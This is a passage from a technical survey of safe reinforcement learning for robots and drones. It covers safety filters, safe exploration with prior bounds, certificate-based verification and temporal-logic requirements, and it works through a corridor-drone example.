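| Barrier-function filter | 132 | 877 | 13 | 17,502 |
| Simplex | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

AutoSafe's advantage over Simplex is clear on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, returns varied so much between seeds that the difference of 134 means little. On the two easier tasks, neither method had any violations, and Simplex had a slightly higher return on one of them. A separate cart-pole test gives more direct evidence about abrupt switching. When the goal was away from the position that the backup controller steers towards, the switching filter stopped reducing its interventions after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply. With smooth mixing, the learned policy gradually took over more of the control. AutoSafe also trained a physical cart-pole in three runs, with the policy running on a small embedded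 computer and issuing 50 commands per second.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault in another safety layer, ATACOM. ATACOM gives each constraint a slack variable that measures the distance to the boundary, and it converts the policy's output into motions that keep the constraint and its slack consistent. Near a boundary, it scales down motion away from the boundary as well as motion towards it. A drone at x = 0.8 returning to the centre would therefore move more slowly than it should.

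ATACOM-DC, a version of ATACOM, first compensates for the motion that would occur without any action. It then computes which boundaries the proposed action would bring the system closer to, and ignores the other constraints. The quadratic programs described earlier already don't change safe inward actions, so the improvement is specific to ATACOM.

Magliano and colleagues tested the change on simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks with 15 seeds. The new version learned faster than the original on every task. Violations were close to zero for both, though sometimes higher for the new version early in training. On a detailed model of an industrial robot arm, the new version learned to hit the puck faster and more accurately. The faster motion may also have caused small violations, because the guarantee assumes a perfect model and the layer's model left out the motor torques and the low-level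 controller.

### Who supplies the model?

The main objection to safety filters is that someone has to provide the barrier function and a bound on the model's error. Cheng and colleagues assume a valid safe set and acknowledge that computing one is difficult. Suttle and colleagues assume that the safe actions in every state are known. AutoSafe requires a backup controller and a safety monitor derived from a model. If what the filter relies on is wrong, it can let a dangerous action through. The barrier-function filter in the table had 17,502 violations on the four-legged robot, far more than the algorithm with no safety mechanism. There would have been none if the barrier condition had been valid and the filter had satisfied it at every step, so at least one of the filter's assumptions failed.

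An error in the boundary is as serious as an error in the dynamics. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.3, the drone with inertia is between the walls, but no action can keep it there. A barrier function that depended only on position would classify this state as safe. The engineer has to exclude all such states, for instance by computing in advance which states the system can recover from, or by training a network to represent the boundary and then checking it.

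Defenders of filters can reply that a crude model is enough if its error has a known bound. In the pendulum test, the mass and length were wrong by 40 per cent and the controller still never left the safe set. Assuming a larger error makes the filter more cautious, which lowers reward but not safety, until the margin becomes so wide that no action satisfies the condition. Data can then narrow the margin. A moderate underestimate need not be disastrous either. In the corridor, a gust twice the assumed size takes the drone only 0.1 past the wall, though even that is too far if touching the wall destroys the drone.

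Ray and colleagues give a more ambitious reply, for systems that move continuously according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f, the drift, is completely unknown. They first prove a limit on what any filter can do. If it knows only the present state, it can't guarantee safety, even when it knows g exactly. At the boundary, whatever action it chooses, some possible drift would push the system out.

The filter can compute the correction from the last command and the velocity just measured, without a model of the drift f. Suppose the drone is moving towards the wall at a speed of 0.3, the last command was u = 0.1, and g = 1. The drift must be 0.2, so changing the command to −0.25 makes the drone retreat at 0.05. In a simulated vehicle-steering task, a policy-gradient algorithm with this filter had no violations during training, while CPO had some, and the two took similar times to learn.

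The engineer still has to supply the barrier function, the directions in which each control pushes the state, and bounds on the strength of each push. The controls must also be able to push the state in every direction independently. A drone whose motors change only its speed doesn't meet this condition, because they don't change its position directly. The proof applies to continuous motion without noise, and in training the guarantee holds only as the time between measurements shrinks to zero. In the corridor, each gust is independent of the last, so the filter can't predict the next gust from the previous step and still needs a bound on the wind.

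## Safety during learning and what must be known first

A safety filter needs a description of the machine before the first trial. Engineers often prefer to learn that description from data, but the machine has to collect the data itself and can break while doing so. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, saw this risk as the main reason reinforcement learning was so rare on physical systems outside academia. The algorithms are expected to find a good policy in the long run, but the policies they try on the way may wreck the system.

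On this view, every policy that runs on the machine must be safe, including the first. The learner has to start from a policy already known to be safe and explore cautiously from there. Some methods limit how much each update can change the policy's parameters. Others learn a model of the dynamics and visit only states where the model's worst plausible error would do no harm, or keep a trusted controller as a backup for situations the model can't predict.

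### Updates that never make the policy worse

If the reward already accounts for damage and the first policy is safe, it is enough that no update lowers the expected return J. A smoothness bound makes this possible. Suppose the gradient of J changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters. Then for any update Δθ,

J(θ + Δθ) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J·Δθ − (L/2)‖Δθ‖².

An ordinary gradient step has Δθ = α∇J, so it raises J by at least α(1 − αL/2)‖∇J‖². This bound is positive for every step size α below 2/L and largest at α = 1/L.

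For Gaussian policies, L has a simple formula:

L = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃) / (1−γ)².

R is the largest possible reward per step. In any state, ξ₂ bounds the average of ‖∇log π‖², and ξ₃ bounds the average size of the second derivative of log π. These averages can be finite even though ∇log π is unbounded. In the corridor, both averages equal x²/0.2², which is at most 25 if the controller clips any position beyond a wall to ±1. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, L is 50 × 10,000 = 500,000.

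The resulting steps are tiny. Suppose the gradient with respect to the gain k is 10, so that raising k by 0.1 would add about 1 to a discounted return that can't exceed 100. The step is then 10/500,000 = 0.00002, and at that rate it would take 18,000 updates to move k from 0.14 to 0.5. Reducing the exploration noise shrinks the steps further, because L becomes a hundred times larger when the noise is cut to a tenth.

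The algorithm also has to work with an estimated gradient ĝ, whose error after N episodes is, with high probability, at most ε/√N for some known ε. It can keep collecting episodes until N reaches 4ε²/‖ĝ‖², at which point the error is at most half the length of ĝ. A step with α = 1/(2L) then raises J by at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). Near an optimum the gradient shrinks, and each halving of it quadruples the number of episodes needed. To learn faster, the designer can accept a weaker guarantee, for example that no policy falls below 90 per cent of the best return so far.

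The return can rise even as the machine becomes less safe, because extra reward for speed can outweigh extra crash penalties.

### Log barriers

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the constraint separate from the reward. Let m = d − J_C be the margin, the amount by which the expected cost is below its limit. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, maximises

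J + η log m, with gradient ∇J − (η/m)∇J_C.

This is the Lagrangian gradient with η/m in place of the multiplier λ. Unlike λ, which depends on past violations, η/m depends only on the current margin and becomes large before a violation can occur. In the earlier problem of maximising 2x subject to x ≤ 1, with η = 0.1, the weight on the constraint is 0.1 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.9 and 10 at x = 0.99. It equals the objective's gradient of 2 at x = 0.95, so the algorithm stops there, slightly short of the limit. With a smaller η, it stops closer to the limit.

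A long step could still jump over the barrier. LB-SGD therefore chooses each step so that it uses up at most half of the remaining margin. If s is the slope of the cost along the step and M is a bound on the cost's curvature, a step length of

m / (2|s| + √(mM))

is short enough. With s = M = 1, this allows a step of 0.33 when the margin is 1, but only 0.005 when the margin is 0.01. Usmanova and colleagues also prove that the barrier keeps the policy at a distance from the limit proportional to η, so the steps don't shrink to nothing.

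The method requires a starting policy that stays below every cost limit by a known margin, and upper bounds on the slope and curvature of every cost. Whenever a policy is near a limit, some small change must move it away from all the limits at once. Under these conditions, every policy the algorithm tries meets the cost limits with high probability, and the final policy is close to a point where no small permitted change would improve performance.

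LB-SGD's weak point is the amount of data it needs. It divides by an estimate of the margin, so small errors in the estimate matter a great deal when the margin is small. To reach accuracy ε in a non-convex problem, it needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/ε⁷, so ten times the accuracy takes ten million times the data. Without constraints, any algorithm for the same kind of problem needs at least on the order of 1/ε⁴ measurements in the worst case. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety requirement, but some of it may be avoidable, since they know of no lower bound for safe optimisation with unknown constraints, even in the convex case.

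LB-SGD was tested on the three robots of Safety Gym, with five random seeds each. The policy took camera images as input and had about 588,000 parameters. Each robot first trained on an easier task with a larger goal area, to provide a safe starting policy, and the goal was then shrunk. When training continued with an augmented Lagrangian method, the multiplier had to adapt to the new task, and the safety costs rose rapidly past the limit. With LB-SGD, the robots stayed within the limit after the goal shrank but earned slightly less reward. The theory doesn't fully cover this test, because the cost estimates came from a learned model and were therefore biased.

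### Safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve a small constrained problem at every update, as CPO does. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, adds a quadratic term to CPO's linear approximation of the cost:

minimise −∇J·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h)
subject to αh(J_C − d) + ∇J_C·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Suppose the gradient of the cost changes by at most L₁ per unit of parameter change. If 1/h is at least L₁, the quadratic term is at least as large as the error of the linear approximation, and therefore

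J_C(new) − d ≤ (1 − αh)(J_C(old) − d).

When αh is below 1, a safe policy keeps at least a fraction 1 − αh of its margin at each update. This is the same condition that a control barrier function imposes on the machine's state, but applied to the policy's parameters.

In the earlier corridor example, CPO could lower the gain from 0.2 to 0.124, where the cost is 31 unsafe steps per 1,000, above the limit of 25. The second derivative of the cost stays below 12,000 until the cost reaches the limit. With 1/h = 12,000 and αh just below 1, RL-SGF can lower the gain only to 0.155, where the cost is 17. This result depends heavily on 1/h. At a gain of 0.2 the second derivative is only about 2,500, and using that value for 1/h would let the gain fall to 0.122, where the cost is 32.

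When the algorithm estimates the costs and gradients from episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes exceeds

max( 2σ² log(1/δ), 2pσ_g² log(p/δ) ) / S².

Here p is the number of policy parameters, σ and σ_g measure how much the cost and its gradient can vary between episodes, and S is the slack the update leaves. In Mestres and colleagues' navigation task, σ is about 32 and the cost is always at most 0.32 below its limit. With αh = 0.5, as in their main test, a small step leaves a slack of at most about 0.16. For δ = 0.05, the first term alone then requires about 240,000 episodes per update.

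The tests used 100 or 200. A simulated robot had to reach a target among five obstacles. In one version it could move in any direction, and in the other it drove on two wheels. The table covers five runs and gives the average return at the end of training and the share of all policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit.

| Method | Free movement: return | Safe policies | Two wheels: return | Safe policies |
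|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | −53.0 | 26.7% | −60.5 | 2.2% |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | −55.5 | 85.4% | −60.7 | 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 | 99.9% | −61.5 | 99.7% |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 | 100.0% | −48.0 | 99.8% |

RL-SGF and CPO were both almost always safe here, so RL-SGF's main advantage was its higher return on the two-wheeled robot. Even with 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4 per cent of RL-SGF's policies were unsafe in the free-movement version, which Mestres and colleagues think suggests that their bound is too cautious. For the two-wheeled robot, they couldn't easily find a safe starting policy other than standing still, so they started from random parameters that were usually unsafe. RL-SGF recovered quickly, but a real robot could have been damaged during the first episodes.

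*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), by the same team, extends the guarantee to a whole training run. With q constraints and H updates, all the policies are safe with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ. Longer runs need a smaller δ for the same confidence, but the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With one constraint, covering 1,500 updates at 95 per cent confidence requires δ = 0.000017, which makes the first term of the formula less than four times its value at δ = 0.05. The method can also reuse trajectories from earlier policies.

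For both log barriers and safe gradient flow, a policy counts as "safe" if its expected cost is within the limit, so individual episodes can still end in a crash.

### Acting only where the worst plausible model is safe

A model of the dynamics can make better use of data, because one measurement of the machine's response gives information about many policies. Suppose the corridor has an unknown, steady draught g(x) and no gusts, so the drone moves according to x′ = x + u + g(x). The engineer knows that the policy u = −0.5x is safe within 0.5 of the centre, and that g changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At x = 0.5 the drone measures a draught of 0.05.

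At x = 0.6, the draught could therefore be anything from −0.15 to 0.25, and the policy would take the drone to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.55. Even 0.55 is closer to the centre than 0.6, so the drone can safely go to 0.6. By the same calculation, it can safely go as far as x = 0.63. From 0.5, the action u = 0.08 takes the drone to 0.63, where it measures the draught again. If the result is still 0.05, the known safe region grows to 0.80, and one more measurement at 0.80 extends it to the wall.

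Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. They use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers v throughout the set where v ≤ c, the system never leaves that set and eventually reaches the goal. Such a set is a region of attraction. A statistical model predicts the next state together with a bound on its own error, which gives an upper bound u(x) on the next value of v. The algorithm checks a grid on which every state lies within τ of a grid point, and requires

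u(x) < v(x) − Kτ, with K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. The extra decrease Kτ accounts for the states between the grid points. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the largest region that passes the check, measures the system at an uncertain point from which it will stay in the region, and repeats.

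In the corridor with v = x², these constants are 2, 3 and 0.5, so K is 11. A grid with τ = 0.01 requires v to fall by at least 0.11 at each step. Within 0.33 of the centre, v is less than 0.11, so no policy can pass the check there. The engineer must already know that the initial policy is safe in this part of the region.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm finds during learning lies inside the true region of attraction. This guarantee requires the model's error bound to hold at all states and actions at once, and after every measurement. In the experiments, the algorithm trained a neural-network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

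The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover random disturbances such as gusts of wind. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Gaussian processes, the usual statistical model for this purpose, become slow as data accumulate. Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with LineBO, a method that uses Gaussian processes to search safely over parameters. On a test function with 20 parameters, LB-SGD took about 3 seconds and LineBO more than 1,000. However, a global model can guide the search to the best safe point, while LB-SGD can get stuck at a local optimum.

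### A trusted controller in reserve

An engineer who already has a reliable controller can let the learned policy act only when that controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose the draught in the corridor never exceeds 0.3 in either direction. If the drone starts within 0.9 of the centre, the controller u = −0.5x keeps it within that range, because |x′| is at most 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. The learned policy proposes an action, and the model predicts a next position of 0.6 ± 0.2. The worst case is 0.8, which is within 0.9, so the drone carries out the action. If the uncertainty were ±0.4, the worst case would be 1.0 and the reliable controller would take over.

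The switching filters described earlier respond to the distance from the boundary. Here switching also depends on the model's uncertainty, so an action far from the walls can trigger a switch if its effect is unfamiliar. If the model's error bounds are correct, the drone always stays where the reliable controller works. As data accumulate, the bounds tighten and the learned policy acts more often.

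However, the drone may learn little about actions it never carries out. If the model's predictions for hard acceleration are uncertain, the reliable controller takes over whenever the policy proposes it, so the data describe only that controller's gentle steering. The drone can get around this by trying slightly harder accelerations in the middle of the corridor, where there is room for error, but only if the response to gentle acceleration helps predict the response to hard acceleration.

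Berkenkamp and colleagues raise a more basic objection to earlier methods with backup policies, which is that it isn't clear how to find such policies. Their method starts from a policy that has to work only in a small region around the goal. An engineer can often design this policy from a crude physical model, because most models are accurate near the goal and get worse further away.

### Why a safe learner needs prior knowledge

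All these methods start with a safe policy and some bound that the learner can't determine. Usmanova and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee safety without assumptions about the constraints, and Berkenkamp and colleagues make the same point about the dynamics. The proof that such assumptions are necessary takes only a few lines.

Take two drones, A and B, that behave identically under every policy in a known safe set. Outside that set, drone B always crashes, while drone A is safe and can earn Δ more reward per episode than any policy inside. Suppose a learner must keep its probability of ever crashing below δ, without knowing which drone it has. On drone B, it can then leave the safe set with probability at most δ. Until it leaves, it receives the same data from both drones, so on drone A it also leaves with probability at most δ. Over T episodes with drone A, its average shortfall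 compared with the best policy is therefore at least

(1 − δ)ΔT.

Learning theorists call this shortfall regret. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, regret is at least 950 after 1,000 episodes. In many learning problems without a safety requirement, good algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. Here the average loss never shrinks, however much data the learner collects. If δ is zero, the learner never improves on its starting set.

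The argument fails when something observable inside the safe set depends on what lies outside. For example, a motor gets hot before it burns out, and a range finder detects a wall before the drone touches it. But such a warning is useful only if the engineer knows how quickly the danger can grow after it. In the corridor, suppose that 7 steps in 1,000 are unsafe at a gain of 0.2, the limit is 25, and the engineer knows that this count changes by at most 600 per unit of gain. Every gain from 0.2 down to 0.17 is then provably safe, because the count is at most 7 + 600 × 0.03 = 25. Without such a bound, the measurement at 0.2 would not show that even a gain of 0.199 is safe.

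Measurements inside the safe set can refute a bound of this kind but can't confirm it. If the drone's measured cost rises at 700 per unit, the assumed bound of 600 was wrong. If the measured rate never exceeds 200, the cost could still rise faster than 600 per unit just beyond the last gain tried. Too high a bound slows learning, as with the tiny steps of the monotonic-improvement method, while too low a bound lets the learner cross the limit even though its calculations still indicate a safe policy.

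A correct bound can still leave the learner far from the best policy. Suppose gains between 0.25 and 0.3 make the drone's frame vibrate dangerously, while some gains below 0.25 are safe and better. A learner that starts at 0.5 and relies only on a bound on how quickly the cost can change will approach 0.3 and stop. It could set the gain directly to 0.2, but its measurements cannot show in advance that this is safe. That would require other information, such as a physical model of the vibration.

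### Training in simulation first

Many engineers reply that the learner should start in a simulator rather than on the real machine. Simulated crashes do no damage, the algorithm can run millions of episodes, and only the finished policy has to be safe. The expected-cost methods described earlier fit this approach well because they don't need a safe starting policy.

A policy that is safe in the simulator may not be safe on the real machine. In the corridor with k = 0.5 and no exploration noise, a simulated wind with standard deviation 0.1 takes the drone out of the safe set about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, so a simulation would almost certainly never show a failure. If the real wind has a standard deviation of 0.3, the drone leaves the safe set about once in 260 steps. The engineer needs a bound on the difference between the simulator and reality, which requires prior knowledge about the machine.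 Training across many simulated winds helps if they include the real wind.

Training only in a simulator also assumes that the machine won't have to learn after deployment. A drone that is fitted with a heavier camera or loses part of a propeller no longer matches its simulator. If it adapts in flight, it has to learn safely on the real system. The policy from the simulator can serve as the starting point only if it is still safe on the changed machine.

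## Safety by proof after training

A policy that behaves well in millions of simulated episodes can still fail in a state that none of them visited. Some engineers therefore fix the trained policy's parameters, switch off the exploration noise and try to prove that the resulting controller is safe from every state in some region. If the proof succeeds, it holds even if the policy gradient was biased or the policy often crashed in the simulator.

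Like a safety filter, the proof requires a model of the machine and bounds on its disturbances. The proof usually takes the form of a certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once checked, imply safety. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions can both serve as certificates. A filter enforces the barrier condition online by changing actions, while a proof must show beforehand that the policy's own actions always satisfy it.

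### Checking infinitely many states

Checking most certificates means proving that an inequality F(x) ≥ 0 holds at every state x in a box. As in the earlier grid tests, a verifier divides the box into cells and checks a stronger inequality at the centre of each cell. If F is L-Lipschitz and every point of a cell lies within r of its centre, then F ≥ Lr at the centre guarantees F ≥ 0 throughout the cell.

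The cost depends heavily on the number of state variables. With a spacing of 0.01, a unit cube has 100 cells along each dimension.

| Dimensions | Cells | Time at a million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | about 317 years |

For a neural network, the simplest provable Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. Three layers that can each stretch a difference by a factor of 5 give L = 125, even if the network's output never changes that fast, so the grid has to be even finer.

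With interval bounds, the verifier takes the range of states in a cell and computes the range of every later quantity, instead of using a single constant for the whole box. Suppose the gusts in the corridor never exceed 0.1 and the policy is u = −0.5x. For the whole corridor, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so the computed range for the next position is [−1.6, 1.6]. This is inconclusive because the calculation treats x and u as independent, although u always opposes x. The cell [0, 1] gives [−0.6, 1.1], which is still too wide. Splitting it in two gives [−0.35, 0.6] for [0, 0.5] and [−0.1, 0.85] for [0.5, 1], both inside the corridor. By symmetry, the same is true of the two matching cells for negative x, so checking four cells is enough to prove that the drone never leaves the corridor.

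Linear bounds keep track of how quantities depend on x. Here they give x′ = 0.5x + w, whose range is [−0.6, 0.6], so one cell is enough. In a neural network, the verifier encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For a common unit, max(0, z), where z ranges over [−1, 1], the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is too high by 0.5 at z = 0. In a smaller cell where z never changes sign, the bound is exact.

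*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier combines these steps. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes bounds for the whole box. If this yields neither a counterexample nor a proof, it keeps splitting the unresolved cells (branch-and-bound) and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, when time runs out, no answer, and a controller without a proof may still be safe.

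### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Let g(x) be the next state under the trained policy and V a Lyapunov function like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues used. The verifier checks that every x in the box satisfies either V(x) ≥ ρ or both of these conditions:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in the box.

The constant κ lies between 0 and 1. Together, these conditions make the states with V below ρ a region of attraction. If this region lies inside the safe set, the proof covers safety as well as stability. The exception for V(x) ≥ ρ excludes states such as the corners of the box, from which the system may leave the box even under a good controller.

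Researchers usually train a second neural network to represent V. In counterexample-guided training, a search finds states that violate the conditions, training adjusts both networks at those states, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds a proof. Training can meet the conditions by making V large almost everywhere, but the proof then covers very few states, because it applies only where V is below ρ. The objective therefore includes a term that rewards a large covered region.

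*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness, which is that correcting individual points doesn't tighten the bounds on whole cells, so the final proof can require a huge number of cells. Their method trains on the bounds, which are differentiable, and splits the cells that fail. For a 2D quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables), verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, and the proven region was 16 times larger. For a controller that received only sensor readings instead of the full state, the method cut verification time from 8.9 hours to 0.8.

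Training fitted each of these controllers together with its certificate, using the known dynamics rather than a policy gradient. The controllers also tend to be small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) used one with two layers of eight units for the same quadrotor, compared with two layers of 64 in Schulman and colleagues' PPO policies.

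Verification can also prove that a barrier function is valid, which safety filters assume without proof. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks that every state in the proposed safe region has at least one permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. On one benchmark, the method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The six benchmarks include a cart-pole with four state variables, and the hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and 3.0 million cells. Most of the cell splitting occurred where the barrier function or its safety condition was close to zero. The proof shows that a safe action exists, but a filter is still needed to choose one.

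### Supermartingales for random disturbances

With random gusts, V can't be certain to fall at every step. It can still fall on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger first used neural networks of this kind to prove that a system reaches a target with probability one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, then added unsafe states. Their certificate proves that the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, if

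1. V is never negative;
2. V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
3. V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
4. at every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The proof uses the classical inequality that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 or less reaches a level M with probability at most 1/M. With M = 1/(1 − p), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 − p. The fixed decrease ensures that a system that never reaches an unsafe state eventually reaches the target.

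This corridor example uses a gain of 0.5, no exploration noise and the original Gaussian wind with standard deviation 0.1. The drone starts within 0.3 of the centre and has to get within 0.2. One candidate is V = (x/0.3)². The expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + 0.01, which is below x² whenever |x| exceeds 0.115, so condition 4 holds. V is at most 1 at the start and equals 11.1 at the walls, which proves that the drone succeeds with probability at least 91 per cent. V = (x/0.3)⁴ also meets the conditions and equals 123 at the walls, which raises the proven bound to 99.2 per cent. The controller is the same in both cases, and its true probability of success is much higher still. The bound depends heavily on the shape of V, which is one reason to train V as a flexible network.

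The guarantee ends once the drone reaches the target. No controller can keep it in the corridor forever under Gaussian wind.

Žikelić and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states, and then trained a network for V. Their verifier used a grid and a Lipschitz constant, and they trained both networks further on the counterexamples it found. Within a three-hour limit, they proved lower bounds on the probability of success of 93.3 per cent for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. These bounds still allow failure in up to about one run in ten.

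Higher probabilities are harder to prove because V has to rise more steeply, and a steeper V needs a finer grid. For p = 99.9999 per cent, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use the logarithm of V, which rises only from 0 to 13.8. This and tighter Lipschitz bounds let them verify probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

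In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues stopped PPO after 20 iterations, then searched for a certificate with the policy fixed. They found none on any of the three tasks. When they let the policy change along with the certificate, they proved 96.7 per cent on the linear system and 80.9 per cent on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The PPO runs were short, and a failed search doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. Still, an engineer who needs a proof should expect to retrain the policy.

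### Reachability and the safety value function

The certificates described so far apply to a particular policy or a particular region. Reachability analysis finds every state from which at least one policy can stay safe. Let h(s) be positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest h along the trajectory under the best possible policy. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for deterministic dynamics:

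V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

For the drone with inertia at x = 0.5 and v = 0.2, full braking stops it at 0.8, so V = 0.2. From the earlier doomed state, x = 0.8 and v = 0.3, it reaches 1.4 even with full braking, so V = −0.4. A barrier function has to exclude the states where V is negative.

This equation is unsuitable for learning because it has many solutions. If h never falls below −5, for example, setting V = −5 everywhere satisfies it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains the remedy that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, a discounted version:

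V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{ h(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

Applying the right-hand side to two guesses for V shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. An actor-critic algorithm can learn V with continuous actions by training the critic to satisfy this equation and the actor to choose actions that raise V.

But discounting can make unsafe states look safe. Suppose h = 1 until an unavoidable crash N steps away, and −1 from then on. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the crash is at least 69 steps away. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but convergence slows. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the safety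 value and proposes an equation that preserves the true boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Even with the right equation, a learned solution is only approximate. Classical solvers compute V on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with dimension. DeepReach, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes it, replaces the grid with a neural network and reduces the error in the equation at randomly sampled states. The samples can't show that the error is zero everywhere. *ConDR* (2026) points out that errors of one sign push the learned value above the true one, so the network labels some unsafe states safe.

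A learned value function can still guarantee safety if there is a proven bound on its error. If the learned value is within e of the true value everywhere, then every state with a learned value above e is safe. A larger e leaves more safe states uncertified. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives such a bound by using a solver to prove that the training error stays below a threshold at every state. When the solver finds a counterexample, training continues on it. The smallest threshold certified in the reported run was 0.243.

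### Requirements written in temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic expresses them with operators like "always" and "eventually". For example, the drone may have to visit x = 0.5, then x = −0.5, and never touch a wall. At x = 0 the right action depends on whether the drone has already visited 0.5, and a policy that receives only the position lacks that information.

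*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) solves this by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Here it needs four states: waiting for 0.5, waiting for −0.5, finished and failed. The automaton changes state as the drone moves, and its state becomes an extra input to the policy. The algorithm gives a reward when the automaton meets its accepting condition. For tasks that never end, such as patrolling between two points, the condition is that certain states recur forever.

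In 2020, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate combined this construction with a deep deterministic policy gradient to handle continuous actions. They used a separate actor and critic for each automaton state, a design from *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). Each actor-critic pair then has a simpler task, such as reaching 0.5 from wherever the drone is.

Rewards of this kind are sparse. In a patrol task between two points, the policy could also keep collecting reward at one point without visiting the other. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) therefore extends the automaton with a memory of past visits and gives reward only for goals that the policy has not reached recently.

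They also show that their method can learn an optimal policy if the discount factor is close enough to one. With more discounting, the wrong policy can have the higher expected return. Suppose a fast route takes 10 steps but hits a wall one time in ten, and a slow route takes 30 steps and always succeeds. For a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the fast route is worth 0.81 and the slow one 0.74. With γ = 0.999, the slow route is worth more, at 0.97 compared with 0.89.

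Even with a suitable discount factor, the policy that maximizes the reward is only as likely as possible to meet the requirement. That probability may be low, the policy gradient may stop at a worse policy, and the policy can still fail during training. Žikelić and colleagues' PPO reward also encoded the requirement that they later tried to prove. For the briefly trained policies, they found no certificate without changing the policy.

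### A verifiable controller beside the neural one

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, want proven safety during training too. Verifying a neural network after every update would take too much computation, so their algorithm, REVEL, verifies only a simple symbolic controller. Each round has three steps:

1. Combine the verified controller with a neural network. The network acts when its action is provably safe, and the verified controller acts otherwise.
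2. Improve the combined policy with gradient updates that keep it safe.
3. Find a symbolic controller that behaves as similarly as possible to the improved policy and can still be proved safe.

In the corridor with gusts of at most 0.1, the symbolic controller could be u = −kx. It keeps the drone between the walls if |1 − k| + 0.1 ≤ 1, so every k from 0.1 to 1.9 is safe. If the reward favours gentle steering and the combined policy comes to behave like k = 0.05, the third step returns k = 0.1.

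REVEL's trusted controller improves from round to round, whereas the ones described earlier stay the same throughout training. In Anderson and colleagues' tests, REVEL kept exploration safe in many scenarios where CPO did not, and it found better policies than earlier methods for verified exploration. Its main limitation is that it needs a simple controller good enough to fall back on. Such a controller may be easy to write for a drone in a corridor but very hard to find for a walking humanoid.

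### How large a system can be verified?

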